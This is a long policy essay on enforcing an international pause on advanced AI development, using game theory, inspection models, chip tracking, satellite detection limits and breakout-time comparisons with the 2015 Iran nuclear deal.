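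Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and the other state gets 0. They lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because racing makes catastrophe more likely. They also lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3 because AGI may not bring lasting dominance. A rival could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres, and a small lead might not be enough for victory. With these payoffs, a state gains nothing by racing if the other holds back.

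Only the order of these payoffs is meant to matter, but the last step produces a tie. If the lone racer got 3.1, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. The argument is stronger if the danger of catastrophe also reduces the lone racer's payoff, as it does in the table above. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether a state that is certain its rival will race should race too. They think such certainty is unrealistic and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. Whether to race in that case also depends on how much a second racer adds to the danger. If competition raised the risk from 20 to 30 percent in the example, a state that raced against a racing rival would get −300, and pausing would be better even if its rival raced.

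A pause is meant to reduce r by giving researchers time to learn how to control ASI. As they succeed, the gain from cheating grows. If r fell from 20 to 5 percent, the gain would rise from −120 to 45. A treaty that had needed no punishment to deter cheating would then need a detection probability of 0.31, assuming a cheater who was caught lost 100. A pause may therefore be hardest to enforce near its end, when each government thinks ASI is almost safe enough to build.

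### Inspection games

The calculations above treat p as fixed, but inspectors choose where to look and a cheat chooses when and where to act. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) models this as a game between an inspector and an "inspectee", a party that has accepted a legal obligation but may have an interest in breaking it. Ideally, the inspector finds a scheme that makes legal behaviour the inspectee's best choice.

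In a simple version, a state gains 100 from a breach if nobody inspects and loses 100 if inspectors come. The inspectorate loses 10 on each inspection, which always stops the breach, and 1,000 on each breach it misses. If the state always complied, the inspectorate would stop inspecting, and the state would then cheat. In the only stable outcome, both act at random. Inspectors come half the time, which makes the state indifferent between cheating and complying. The state cheats 1 percent of the time, which makes the inspectorate indifferent between losing 10 and taking a 1 percent risk of losing 1,000.

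Raising the state's loss to 400 does not reduce this 1 percent, because inspectors then come less often, 20 percent of the time, and the state has as much reason to cheat as before. The inspectorate does better if it can commit in advance to an inspection rate. If the state's loss is 100 and the inspectorate credibly announces that it will inspect 51 percent of the time, the state's best choice is to comply. The inspectorate then spends about 5 units on average, compared with the 10 it lost before.

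*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this "leadership" and shows that it applies naturally to inspections. It is a reason to write the frequency of inspections into the text of a pause treaty and to fund them years ahead. The parties know that an inspectorate that has found nothing for five years will be under pressure to cut its budget.

Limited resources also weaken deterrence if the state can see when inspections have been used up. Suppose the inspectorate has the resources for one visit in two months, and the state sees whether it has taken place. If inspectors come in the first month, the state can cheat safely in the second. Even if the inspectorate follows its best plan, which is to come in the first month with probability one third, the state can expect to gain about 33 units by cheating. If the state could not tell whether the visit had taken place, its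 expected gain would be zero. A treaty that limits each party to a known number of short-notice inspections a year has the same weakness once those inspections have been used.

Much of the field concerns records that the inspected party supplies and may have falsified. One standard problem is material accountancy, which means checking whether a nuclear plant's records account for all its material. A register of AI chips would raise similar questions. If a state declares 10,000 chips and has secretly moved 500, inspectors who check 50 at random have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If it has moved only 50, the chance is 22 percent. Sampling is therefore good at catching the large diversions that matter most under a high training limit, but much worse at catching the small ones that matter under MIRI's lower one.

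### False alarms

A missing chip may be a sign of cheating, but it may also have broken down, or a clerk may have miscounted. Inspection games grew partly out of statistical testing, in which an investigator can miss a real effect or see one that is not there. An inspectorate that reports every discrepancy as a breach will catch more cheats but also accuse more innocent governments.

Most accusations could be false even if inspectors are fairly accurate. Suppose they make 200 inspections a year for ten years, and only one of these 2,000 inspections takes place at a site with a real breach. If they detect 80 percent of real breaches and raise false alarms in 2 percent of the other inspections, they will raise about 40 false alarms. An alarm would have only about a 2 percent chance of being genuine. A second, independent inspection after each alarm would cut false alarms to fewer than one on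 average and raise the chance that a confirmed alarm is genuine to about 44 percent. But requiring both inspections to find the breach would lower the chance of catching it from 80 to 64 percent.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a government that may be punished anyway has less reason to comply. Let f be the probability that others wrongly punish a complying state. Compliance is then worth −fL, and the condition becomes

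p > (G + fL) / (G + L).

If f is 10 percent, the p needed for a loss of 400 to deter a gain of 100 rises from 0.20 to 0.28. However large the loss becomes, p must still exceed f. A pause therefore cannot rely on a few inspectors and a severe punishment, because no punishment can make up for inspectors who cannot tell cheaters from compliant states. A state that expected frequent mistakes might also refuse to join.

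A treaty can call for a mild response to a first alarm and save severe measures for breaches that inspectors have confirmed. But confirming a breach takes time, which the other parties may not have.

### A long future helps enforcement and delays agreement

Governments that deal with each other for decades can also punish cheating by cheating in return, as in the tariff model of Downs and colleagues. This can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. Political scientists say the "shadow of the future" is long when states care a lot about later gains and expect to keep dealing with each other.

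Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models a treaty in two stages. States first bargain over which of several possible deals to adopt, and then face a repeated prisoner's dilemma over whether to keep it. In the enforcement stage, a state that cheats enjoys a higher income for a certain time, the detection lag, before the other side notices and reacts. After that, cooperation ends for good. Call the lag T and the yearly rate at which the state discounts the future d. If cooperation earns the state z a year, undetected cheating earns a, and the breakdown of cooperation costs c, it keeps the treaty when

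d × T ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)].

Suppose z and c are 0.5 and d is 10 percent. If cheating earns 2 a year, the treaty can hold as long as cheating is detected within about five years. If cheating earns 10, it must be detected within about one year. Lopsided deals are more fragile. When cheating earns 2 a year, a state that earns only 0.2 from cooperation will cheat if detection takes longer than 3.3 years.

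The same long future makes a deal harder to reach. Fearon has two states hold out for their preferred terms, each hoping that the other will give in. If they expect the treaty to last, better terms are worth more, and another year without agreement matters less by comparison. In one of his examples, with a discount rate of 10 percent, the average delay in the least efficient outcome is a year. His formula gives two years at 5 percent and five years at 2 percent. These figures assume only two possible deals. States that can compromise between the two may agree sooner, though Fearon notes that bargaining theory is unclear on this.

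If a pause might last decades, the United States and China would have strong reasons to hold out for better terms. A pause could preserve the American lead, so China could ask for time to catch up first, and each would want to limit what the other's inspectors may see. Fearon's model suggests that a short, renewable pause would be easier to agree on. A fixed end date gives states a reason to cheat just before it, but Fearon thinks this matters little because the effect largely disappears when nobody is sure of the date.

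Like Downs and colleagues, Fearon thinks that governments seldom bargain seriously over deals they cannot enforce. Instead, they may avoid talks, sign vague statements, or discuss how to make monitoring possible. The statements from the Trump-Xi meetings fit this pattern, but a government that simply did not want a pause would behave the same way.

His model fits ordinary arms control better than a race to ASI, because if a state cheats and builds something that ends the rivalry, there are no later rounds in which to punish it.

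### Does minimax regret rule out a pause?

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* (2026), an online essay, starts from this last point. It takes the danger of ASI seriously but argues that no rational, self-preserving state would choose to pause. According to the essay, a pause can succeed only if the game continues indefinitely, states can verify compliance, pausing is the rational choice, and uncertainty favours caution. It argues that none of these conditions holds.

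On the first condition, the essay cites the "folk theorem" from game theory, which holds that cooperation can survive in repeated games if players care enough about the future. It claims that this requires some chance that the game goes on forever, and that the race to ASI has none because someone will eventually win. That requirement is too strong. A game with a 5 percent chance of ending each year is certain to end at some point, yet it lasts 20 years on average, which can be long enough to sustain cooperation. The essay makes a stronger point when it adds that a player can end this game on purpose and profit from doing so. The threat of later retaliation then cannot deter cheating, so the treaty has to rely on catching the cheat before it finishes. That is harder than retaliating later, but the condition p > G/(G + L) already allows for it.

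The claim that nobody can verify compliance rests on the fact that dangerous research resembles ordinary software work. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* replies that inspectors with access to data centres, staff and records could make it extremely difficult to hide unapproved training. The author's reply to a commenter concedes that chip factories and data centres are easier to check than software, but objects that the real danger is a level of capability, and that limiting computation helps only if computation remains a good guide to capability. MIRI's plan to restrict algorithmic research is partly a response to this serious objection.

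The essay's central argument rests on minimax regret, a rule for choosing between options when the probabilities are unknown. Regret is the difference between the result a state gets and the best result it could have had in the circumstances, and the rule is to choose the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. According to the essay, a state that pauses may find that its rival has secretly won, which would be an enormous loss, while a state that cheats risks only sanctions or an attack on its data centres. By this reasoning, a state should cheat however dangerous it believes ASI to be.

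The payoffs from the earlier example can be used to test this. They are 100 for winning, −100 for a rival's victory and −1,000 for ruin.

| Possibilities the state considers | Worst regret from pausing | Worst regret from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| No ruin; punishment costs 100 | 200 | 100 |
| No ruin; punishment costs 400 | 200 | 400 |
| ASI may ruin everyone, whoever builds it; punishment costs 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
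| The rival's ASI may cause ruin where the state's own would not, or the reverse; punishment costs 100 | 1,100 | 1,000 |

The essay's conclusion holds in the first row, but a larger punishment reverses it, and so does the possibility of ruin. The author concedes in a footnote that the essay's assumption is open to dispute if the punishment is nuclear war. When the commenter pointed out that the builder might lose too, the author agreed that this makes the prize a lottery, but replied that the problem of verification stays the same. That is true, but if the builder might lose too, the essay can no longer assume that cheating has only a modest downside.

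The last row slightly favours cheating. It describes a government that fears its rival will be reckless and trusts its own scientists, as many governments probably would. But the rule treats this possibility the same whether its probability is 50 percent or one in a million, so the verdict depends entirely on which possibilities the government lists.

The author's defence is that nobody can know the probabilities, but a government does not need exact ones. In the stag hunt with a 20 percent risk of ruin, pausing is the better choice if the government believes that the chance of its rival racing is below 60 percent. The essay maintains that a state must be confident that this chance is "very close to zero", but in the example that is true only when the perceived risk of ruin is just above 9 percent. Below 9 percent, pausing would not be the better choice even if the rival were certain to comply.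 The regret argument also does not show that pausing is "dominated", as the essay claims, because a dominated option does worse than another whatever the rival does, and in the stag hunt pausing does better if the rival also pauses.

The essay is more persuasive about who would cheat. Governments that take the danger seriously have the least reason to start a secret project, so those that start one will tend to be the least worried and take the fewest precautions. The average government's view of the risk is therefore a poor guide to how much detection and punishment a treaty needs, and a secret project that succeeds is likely to be more dangerous than an open one.

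## What can be detected, and at what size

Nobody has measured the detection probabilities in these examples. The real probabilities would depend mainly on how many chips a violator needs and where it keeps them. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: keeping declared chips within the rules, bringing newly made chips under control, and finding undeclared chips. They compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that these concentrate on declared chips, although the search for hidden ones is likely to fail first.

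If inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a declared building, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty takes effect, because the hidden stock cannot grow afterwards. If new chips keep escaping this tracking, inspectors have to keep searching.

### The chips that already exist

Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on AI hardware. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips, counted in H100-equivalents, to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

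It is easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is. Epoch had identified the buildings that house about 15 percent of the chips, though it was looking only for very large sites. An older Epoch dataset covered 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI clusters by computing power in early 2025, and only about 2 percent of the chips that Nvidia had designed for sale in China. Intelligence agencies presumably know more, and treaty inspectors could demand company records that Epoch never saw. Even so, estimates of the total can contain large errors. In April 2026 Epoch found that it had overstated the total by about a million H100-equivalents, roughly as many as Koopmanschap and Barten expect to stay untraced.

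The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, is more optimistic. It estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the group's plan for a deal between the two countries. Most of the chips are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and the governments would trace the others through the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC.

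The missing 1.5 percent still matters, because out of 20.2 million chips it would be about 300,000. If one state held them all and ran them at 40 percent of peak speed, it could perform 10^27 FLOP in a little over three months. (Earlier examples assumed 50 percent, but a secret project would probably run less smoothly than a commercial one.) Scher and colleagues make the same point against proposals to monitor only new chips. New production will soon far exceed the existing stock, but the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

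### What satellites can see

A data centre turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs large cooling equipment to remove the heat. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a building this small stands out in a satellite image.

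The contrast fades quickly as sites shrink. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only the kind of cooling that many ordinary buildings have, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. They conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 MW and mostly miss smaller ones.

The 10 MW figure rests on a single study. In 2025 Joshua Clymer tested a classifier that identifies data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller sites, the largest of which used 3.2 MW. Because the sample had so few small sites, and none between 3.2 and 10 MW, the test cannot show exactly where detection begins to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can. The most conspicuous kind of cooling equipment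 makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, which gives some independent support for a limit around this size.

Electricity records could help, but they have the same problem with small data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 MW, which is probably too low because it misses many Chinese sites. Inspectors could eventually visit that many. But by the same estimate, 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 MW, and millions of other businesses use as much power as the smallest of these. Electricity records also come from utilities that a cheating government may control, whereas satellites need nobody's permission.

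All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They call this range very uncertain.

### From size to time

A hidden site could achieve more the longer it runs. The table again assumes 40 percent of peak speed, and its third column applies to sites nobody has tried to hide.

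| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | Detection by satellite | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Reliable | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly reliable | 3 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Poor | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | None | 290 days | 80 years |
| 16 | 16 kW | None | 5 years | 500 years |

Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the highest in the published proposals, satellites would make cheating much harder. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about eight years to reach the limit, so reaching it within a year would take roughly 100,000. Satellites would help little under MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, because a site small enough that they would probably miss it could exceed the limit in a month. Enforcing a strict limit therefore requires tracking chips and finding informants.

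Detection also has to come in time. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate which sizes of site can be detected, but not how long a search would take. For a run of 290 days, a 7 percent chance of detection each month would give inspectors about a 50 percent chance of finding the site before the run finished. A three-day run would be over before they could react, so they would have to find the site while the cheat was still building it or collecting the chips. How much time other states would then have to act depends on the breakout time.

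The size of site that matters is also shrinking as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, the same rate as in the earlier example. At that rate, a task that takes 10,000 H100-equivalents today would take about 100 in a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, or nearly two years' progress at the usual rate.

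### Following new chips from the factory

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier MIRI report, advises governments to track chips rather than rely on detecting secret data centres. Chips come from a narrow supply chain and are closer to what the treaty is meant to control. Searching for individual data centres can also be inadequate if several can work together as one.

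Under the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factories that make its logic and memory through testing, packaging and assembly to its installation in a declared facility. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Each party would register its larger clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update the register every 90 days. It would have to announce any transfer of chips two weeks ahead and let inspectors watch. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so a party could not account for missing chips just by saying they had broken.

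Because so few firms can make advanced chips, governments could halt production if tracking failed. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a reliable last resort for now, since nobody could build a secret factory capable of making frontier chips. They expect secret factories to become possible as violations come to require less computation, because older and simpler chips would then be enough. Even then, a factory would be easier to find than the small data centres that inspectors would already be struggling to locate.

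Smugglers bring large numbers of advanced chips into China despite US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. Indictments and press investigations support nearly 300,000, and the rest allows for undetected smuggling.

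A treaty could do better than export controls, which China has no obligation to help enforce. Under a treaty, the country receiving the chips would have to declare them, and inspectors could compare its register with the manufacturers' sales records. This would catch private smugglers, but a cheating government would not declare smuggled chips. If it also made its own chips, there would be no foreign sales records to compare, and inspectors would need to be inside the factories. China's efforts to replace Nvidia's chips make factory inspections more important, but after spending years building its own chip industry, China may be slow to let foreigners into the plants.

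### Checking declared data centres

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. The same data centre can train a new model or run an existing one for customers (inference), and a pause treaty would ban only the larger training runs. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called "compute accounting", in which the operator keeps a register of everything its chips have done. Inspectors check a sample of the entries, for instance by rerunning some of the work on computers that both sides trust. The operator then shows that too little chip time is left over for a forbidden run.

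At a large site, inspectors need an extremely accurate account of the computing work done. A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents performs more than 10^27 FLOP in a year at 40 percent of peak speed. If inspectors accounted for 99 percent of that work, the other 1 percent would still be 12 times MIRI's limit for a single run. To rule out a run of that size, they would have to account for all but about 0.08 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that declared sites do not become harder to police as the limit falls, because inspectors monitor each chip individually. This is true if inspectors can see directly what each chip is doing, but much less so if they infer it from totals.

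Inspectors could also restrict training physically, by dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Chips constantly exchange large amounts of data during training, while a model answering questions sends out only text. The groups could therefore still run existing models, but they could not easily combine for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would require physical access to the chips but only minor changes to existing technology.

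*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting devices on every cable between an AI cluster and the outside world. Each device would compute a hash of the data passing through, a short code that changes if the data changes. The hashes would reveal almost nothing about the data, but they would commit the operator to a record of it. An auditor could later pick any hash and demand the data behind it, which would go to a facility that checks it for compliance without exposing it. The aim is to make smuggling out the results of undeclared work infeasible. This would not prevent a forbidden training run, but a model that cannot leave a monitored building is less useful to whoever trained it.

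The most comprehensive survey is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Corporation working paper. It describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper covers rules on the use of thousands of chips over several months, so it leaves out the smallest runs that MIRI would ban.

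Much of the monitoring technology does not yet exist. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until substantial research has been done, and Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the approaches they surveyed would need years of research. The Astral Codex Ten post estimates that the AI Futures Project's monitoring system would take one to two years to prepare. Governments that want to act sooner could start with human inspectors, cameras and chip counts, which require no new technology. Under the website draft, if inspectors cannot tell what some chips are doing, the operator must switch them off and let the inspectors check that they stay off.

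### Informants and challenge inspections

People can expose a hidden site of any size. A secret project needs engineers who know how to train large models, and Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. The book's draft treaty would have inspectors interview such researchers and keep track of where they work.

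Intelligence agencies would also look for secret AI projects without asking permission. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of security devices attached to AI chips, expect agencies to watch for researchers whose behaviour changes in a way that suggests they have joined such a project, look for front companies and try to penetrate rival intelligence services. Agencies would start with those who have a motive to cheat and try to learn their plans, so this approach does not depend on the size of the building.

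The draft treaty would require parties to grant whistleblowers and their families asylum or other protection. Secrecy agreements could not bind whistleblowers, and retaliating against them would breach the treaty. How well this works depends on how many people know about a secret project and how loyal they are. If each person had a 0.1 percent chance each month of reporting the project, then over ten months a project with 200 people would have an 86 percent chance of exposure, and one with 20 people would have an 18 percent chance.

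Such figures are probably too hopeful for a closed country, where people who might talk have the most to fear. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet 14 years passed before a senior defector revealed its scale. A protected channel for reports and a promise of asylum might have shortened that delay, but the scientists could not easily travel. Some also thought they were doing nothing wrong, because they believed that the United States had a secret programme too. Engineers in a secret AI project might likewise tell themselves that a rival has one.

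Tips are useful only if someone can check them. Under the draft, a government must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a call for a challenge inspection. During that time inspectors may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Nobody could dismantle a large data centre unnoticed in a day, but a small cluster is easier to move.

The draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, unless a majority of the Executive Council raises the number. The inspections can therefore follow up specific evidence but could not replace a search. The inspected government and the government that asked for the inspection must both approve the inspectors. This protects against spies on the team but could cause delay unless the parties have agreed on the names in advance.

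### Training across many small sites

Limits on clusters are based on the assumption that large training runs need large clusters. Developers usually keep the chips for a run close together because the chips must exchange data quickly. In distributed training, separate groups of chips each work on part of the data and share their results over slower connections such as the internet. If this worked well enough, a state could in theory carry out a large run without a large site.

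MIRI's agreement already forbade this, since it treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that a ban may not be enforceable. Each group of chips could be small enough to escape registration, and an inspector who found one would have trouble proving that it was part of a larger cluster. The post describes a literature review and a simulation of how well models would train over such networks, extrapolated to sizes that nobody has yet attempted.

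MIRI responded by adding a memory limit to its speed limit, so its rules now also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Fewer chips fit under this limit, so a cheat would need five times as many separate groups of chips and nearly twice the money. MIRI estimates that the operation would then require tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and considers it highly unlikely to stay secret.

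The number of sites does help the inspectors. If there were 20,000 sites and each had only a one in 20,000 chance of being found, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. But one site would give them at most a handful of chips and a possible lead. MIRI says only that inspections "may find evidence" connecting a site to the others. Its estimates also come from a summary of a forthcoming report, and they depend on how quickly methods for training over slow connections improve, which is why the website draft lists distributed training as a restricted research subject.

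The supply of chips is the more robust obstacle to distributed training. Twenty thousand sites with 16 H100-equivalents each would need 320,000. If a first inventory found 98.5 percent of the world's chips, as the AI Futures Project estimates, and no new ones leaked out, 300,000 would remain untraced, slightly too few to fill those sites. If the inventory missed a fifth of the chips, as Epoch's ownership records still do, distributed training would remain a serious threat.

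### What inspectors learn besides compliance

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is so rare because the inspections needed to verify compliance can also reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a later crisis or war. Some treaties fail because any inspection thorough enough to verify compliance would also reveal too much.

Suppose a pause is worth 30 units to a government, and counting chips at declared sites would catch 30 percent of breaches but reveal secrets worth 5. Regular visits would catch 55 percent and reveal secrets worth 20, and full access would catch 80 percent and reveal secrets worth 60. If deterrence needs a detection probability of 0.50, as it does when a cheat stands to lose as much as it could gain, regular visits are acceptable to everyone. If it needs 0.80, only full access is enough, and the government would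 rather have no treaty. Heavier punishment makes agreement easier here because it lowers the detection probability needed, and so how much each side must reveal.

In *Proving the Negative*, an essay for the security website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) applies the argument to AI by comparing data centres with missile silos and fermenters. Silos are large, fixed and have no other use, so satellites can count them. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspectors can find out which only by entering a plant full of commercial secrets. A large cluster is as visible as a silo but, like a fermenter, has both civilian and military uses. An inspector checking the size of a training run might also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do military work, and how its best laboratory organises its research.

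Daley thinks better monitoring technology could make this worse. AI that is good at spotting a forbidden training run will also be good at drawing other conclusions from the same data. Governments must consider what a rival could infer from the records in ten years, with better AI, as well as what it can infer now. A worried government gives inspectors less access. The other side then has more doubts and asks for more access, which worries the government further. Domestic opponents of the treaty can speed up this cycle by presenting every remaining doubt as proof that nobody can verify the treaty.

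In 1963, during talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. No scientist had calculated either number. Other disagreements remained, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

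The case is less discouraging than it looks, because the Soviet Union later accepted inspectors at its own missile bases under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Gorbachev's priorities differed from those of Khrushchev, who had made the earlier offer, which suggests that how much exposure a government will tolerate depends heavily on how much it wants the agreement. A state that feared ASI as much as MIRI does would accept a lot of espionage to prevent it. Daley is considering a milder agreement, under which both sides keep developing AI but declare their large training runs, and they would gain less by agreeing to it.

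Daley proposes that inspection systems should have "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The taps that record only hashes are an attempt at something similar. Daley regards it as conjecture that such filters can work against a hostile state, and he notes that no filter limits what intelligence agencies learn by other means. He also suggests that experts from both sides test monitoring systems together before negotiations begin, as seismologists did for two decades before the 1996 test ban treaty.

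A strict pause could avoid part of this problem, because inspectors would only need to confirm that the chips have no power, not examine their work. This would reveal little beyond how many chips there are and where. A government with secrets to protect could close its most sensitive data centres rather than open them to foreigners. This would be expensive, since the chips could no longer run permitted models either. A data centre that has only been switched off can also start again as soon as someone restores the power.

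## Breakout time and withdrawal

A state that switches its chips back on still has to train the forbidden model, and the other parties can use that time to stop it. Breakout time is how long a state would need, from the moment it starts to breach, to reach the forbidden capability. Detection helps only if some of that time remains when the other parties are ready to act:

margin = breakout time − (time to detect + time to confirm + time to act).

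Suppose a secret project needs 18 months. Inspectors find it in month 7 and take two months to confirm that it is a breach, and governments take another three to stop it. The project ends in month 12, with a margin of six months.

If better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, as in the earlier examples, then after two years the same project would take two months. Inspectors who need seven months to find it would arrive long after it had finished. Even if an informant reported it on the first day, confirming the report and acting on it would take five months.

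| When the project starts | Time it needs | Latest point at which finding it helps |
|---|---|---|
| When the treaty takes effect | 18 months | Month 13 |
| Six months later | 10 months | Month 5 |
| One year later | 6 months | Month 1 |
| Two years later | 2 months | None |

At this rate the original six-month margin disappears in less than five months. The chance of finding the project in time also falls. With a 5 percent chance of detection each month, inspectors would have a 60 percent chance of finding the 18-month project before it finished, but only a 49 percent chance of finding it by month 13. For a project that started a year later, the chance of finding it in time would be 5 percent.

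The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because better algorithms do not shorten every part of a project. If collecting chips and hiring engineers took six of the 18 months, the project would still take more than seven months after two years of algorithmic progress. Inspectors could stop it if they found it within about the first ten weeks. A ban on algorithms research would also help. If it slowed the yearly gain from a factor of three to 1.2, the original margin would last a little over two years.

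### The one-year target in the Iran deal

In nuclear arms control, breakout time usually means the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in a deal with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. American officials thought Iran's breakout time was then two or three months, and they wanted it to be at least a year.

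Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope uranium-235, power stations generally use uranium with 3 to 5 percent, and bombs use about 90 percent. Centrifuges raise this share, and engineers measure the effort in separative work units. Producing enough bomb-grade uranium for one bomb from natural uranium takes roughly 5,400 units. For ten years the deal let Iran enrich uranium with only 5,060 of its oldest type of centrifuge, which together could do about 4,500 units a year. Iran would therefore have needed about 14 months to produce enough for a bomb from natural uranium.

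The deal also capped Iran's stockpile for 15 years at 300 kilograms of uranium compound, enriched to no more than 3.67 percent. Using all of that stock would have saved Iran about 900 units of work, cutting the breakout time to about a year. Enriching natural uranium to 3.67 percent takes about three quarters of the work needed to reach bomb grade, so if Iran had kept enough of this uranium for a bomb, the same centrifuges could have finished in about four months. Before the deal Iran had enough for several bombs, and it sent most of this to Russia in December 2015.

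These limits covered known sites, and a secret enrichment plant could have evaded them. Inspectors therefore also monitored uranium mills and centrifuge production. A dispute over access to a suspected site could last up to 24 days, which was tolerable when the breakout time was a year. Iran would then have needed more months to turn the uranium into a usable weapon.

The deal failed for other reasons. The United States left in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and from 2019 Iran openly exceeded the limits. In 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, put the breakout time at about 12 days. Inspectors had reported most of Iran's steps, but governments disagreed about how to respond, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites.

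### A breakout target for AI

A proposal published online in September 2026, just before the Trump-Xi summit in Washington, applies this method to AI. It would cap AI capability far enough below the dangerous level that a skilled, well-funded team would need two or three years to reach that level. It counts an AI as dangerous if it can improve its own successors without human help or could carry out attacks with biological weapons. The target is longer than Iran's because progress in AI is harder to predict. If the true time were a third of the estimate, a three-year estimate would still leave governments a year to react, while a one-year estimate would leave them four months.

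The author argues that a limit just below the danger line would not be enough, because each new model speeds up research on the next, so the last steps take the least time. The author contrasts this with uranium, where every pound takes the same work. But each further percentage point of enrichment takes less work, so most of the work of making bomb material comes before the uranium looks dangerous. A permitted AI model may likewise be much closer to a forbidden one than it appears.

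Regulators could keep the breakout time long by permitting less capable models or fewer chips. In the paper's hypothetical example, freezing AI at GPT-6 with a given number of chips might leave the same breakout time as freezing it at a slightly weaker model with twice as many. The limits would also change with events. If somebody leaked a much better training method, the authority might order companies to destroy their newest models. If somebody released a powerful model to the public, the authority might cut the number of chips anyone could hold.

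The author believes that fully self-improving AI is only one or two years away at the current pace, which is already less than the target, and therefore suggests destroying the parameters of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. But the author also estimates that the best publicly downloadable models are only six to eight months behind the leaders, so this would set AI development back by no more than that. The destruction would also be hard to verify, because inspectors could not prove that a company had kept no copy of a model, whereas they could weigh the uranium that Iran sent abroad.

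A cheater would have fewer chips than the whole industry has now and so would progress more slowly, which makes the two-year target more plausible than it first seems. Still, negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal could use the physics of enrichment to calculate how each limit would affect breakout time, and nobody can yet do that for AI.

### When the chips keep multiplying

Freezing the models is not enough if the number of chips keeps growing. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how this growth would affect a pause between two rival countries. Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind and that both countries' computing power doubles every six months, even while they obey the agreement.

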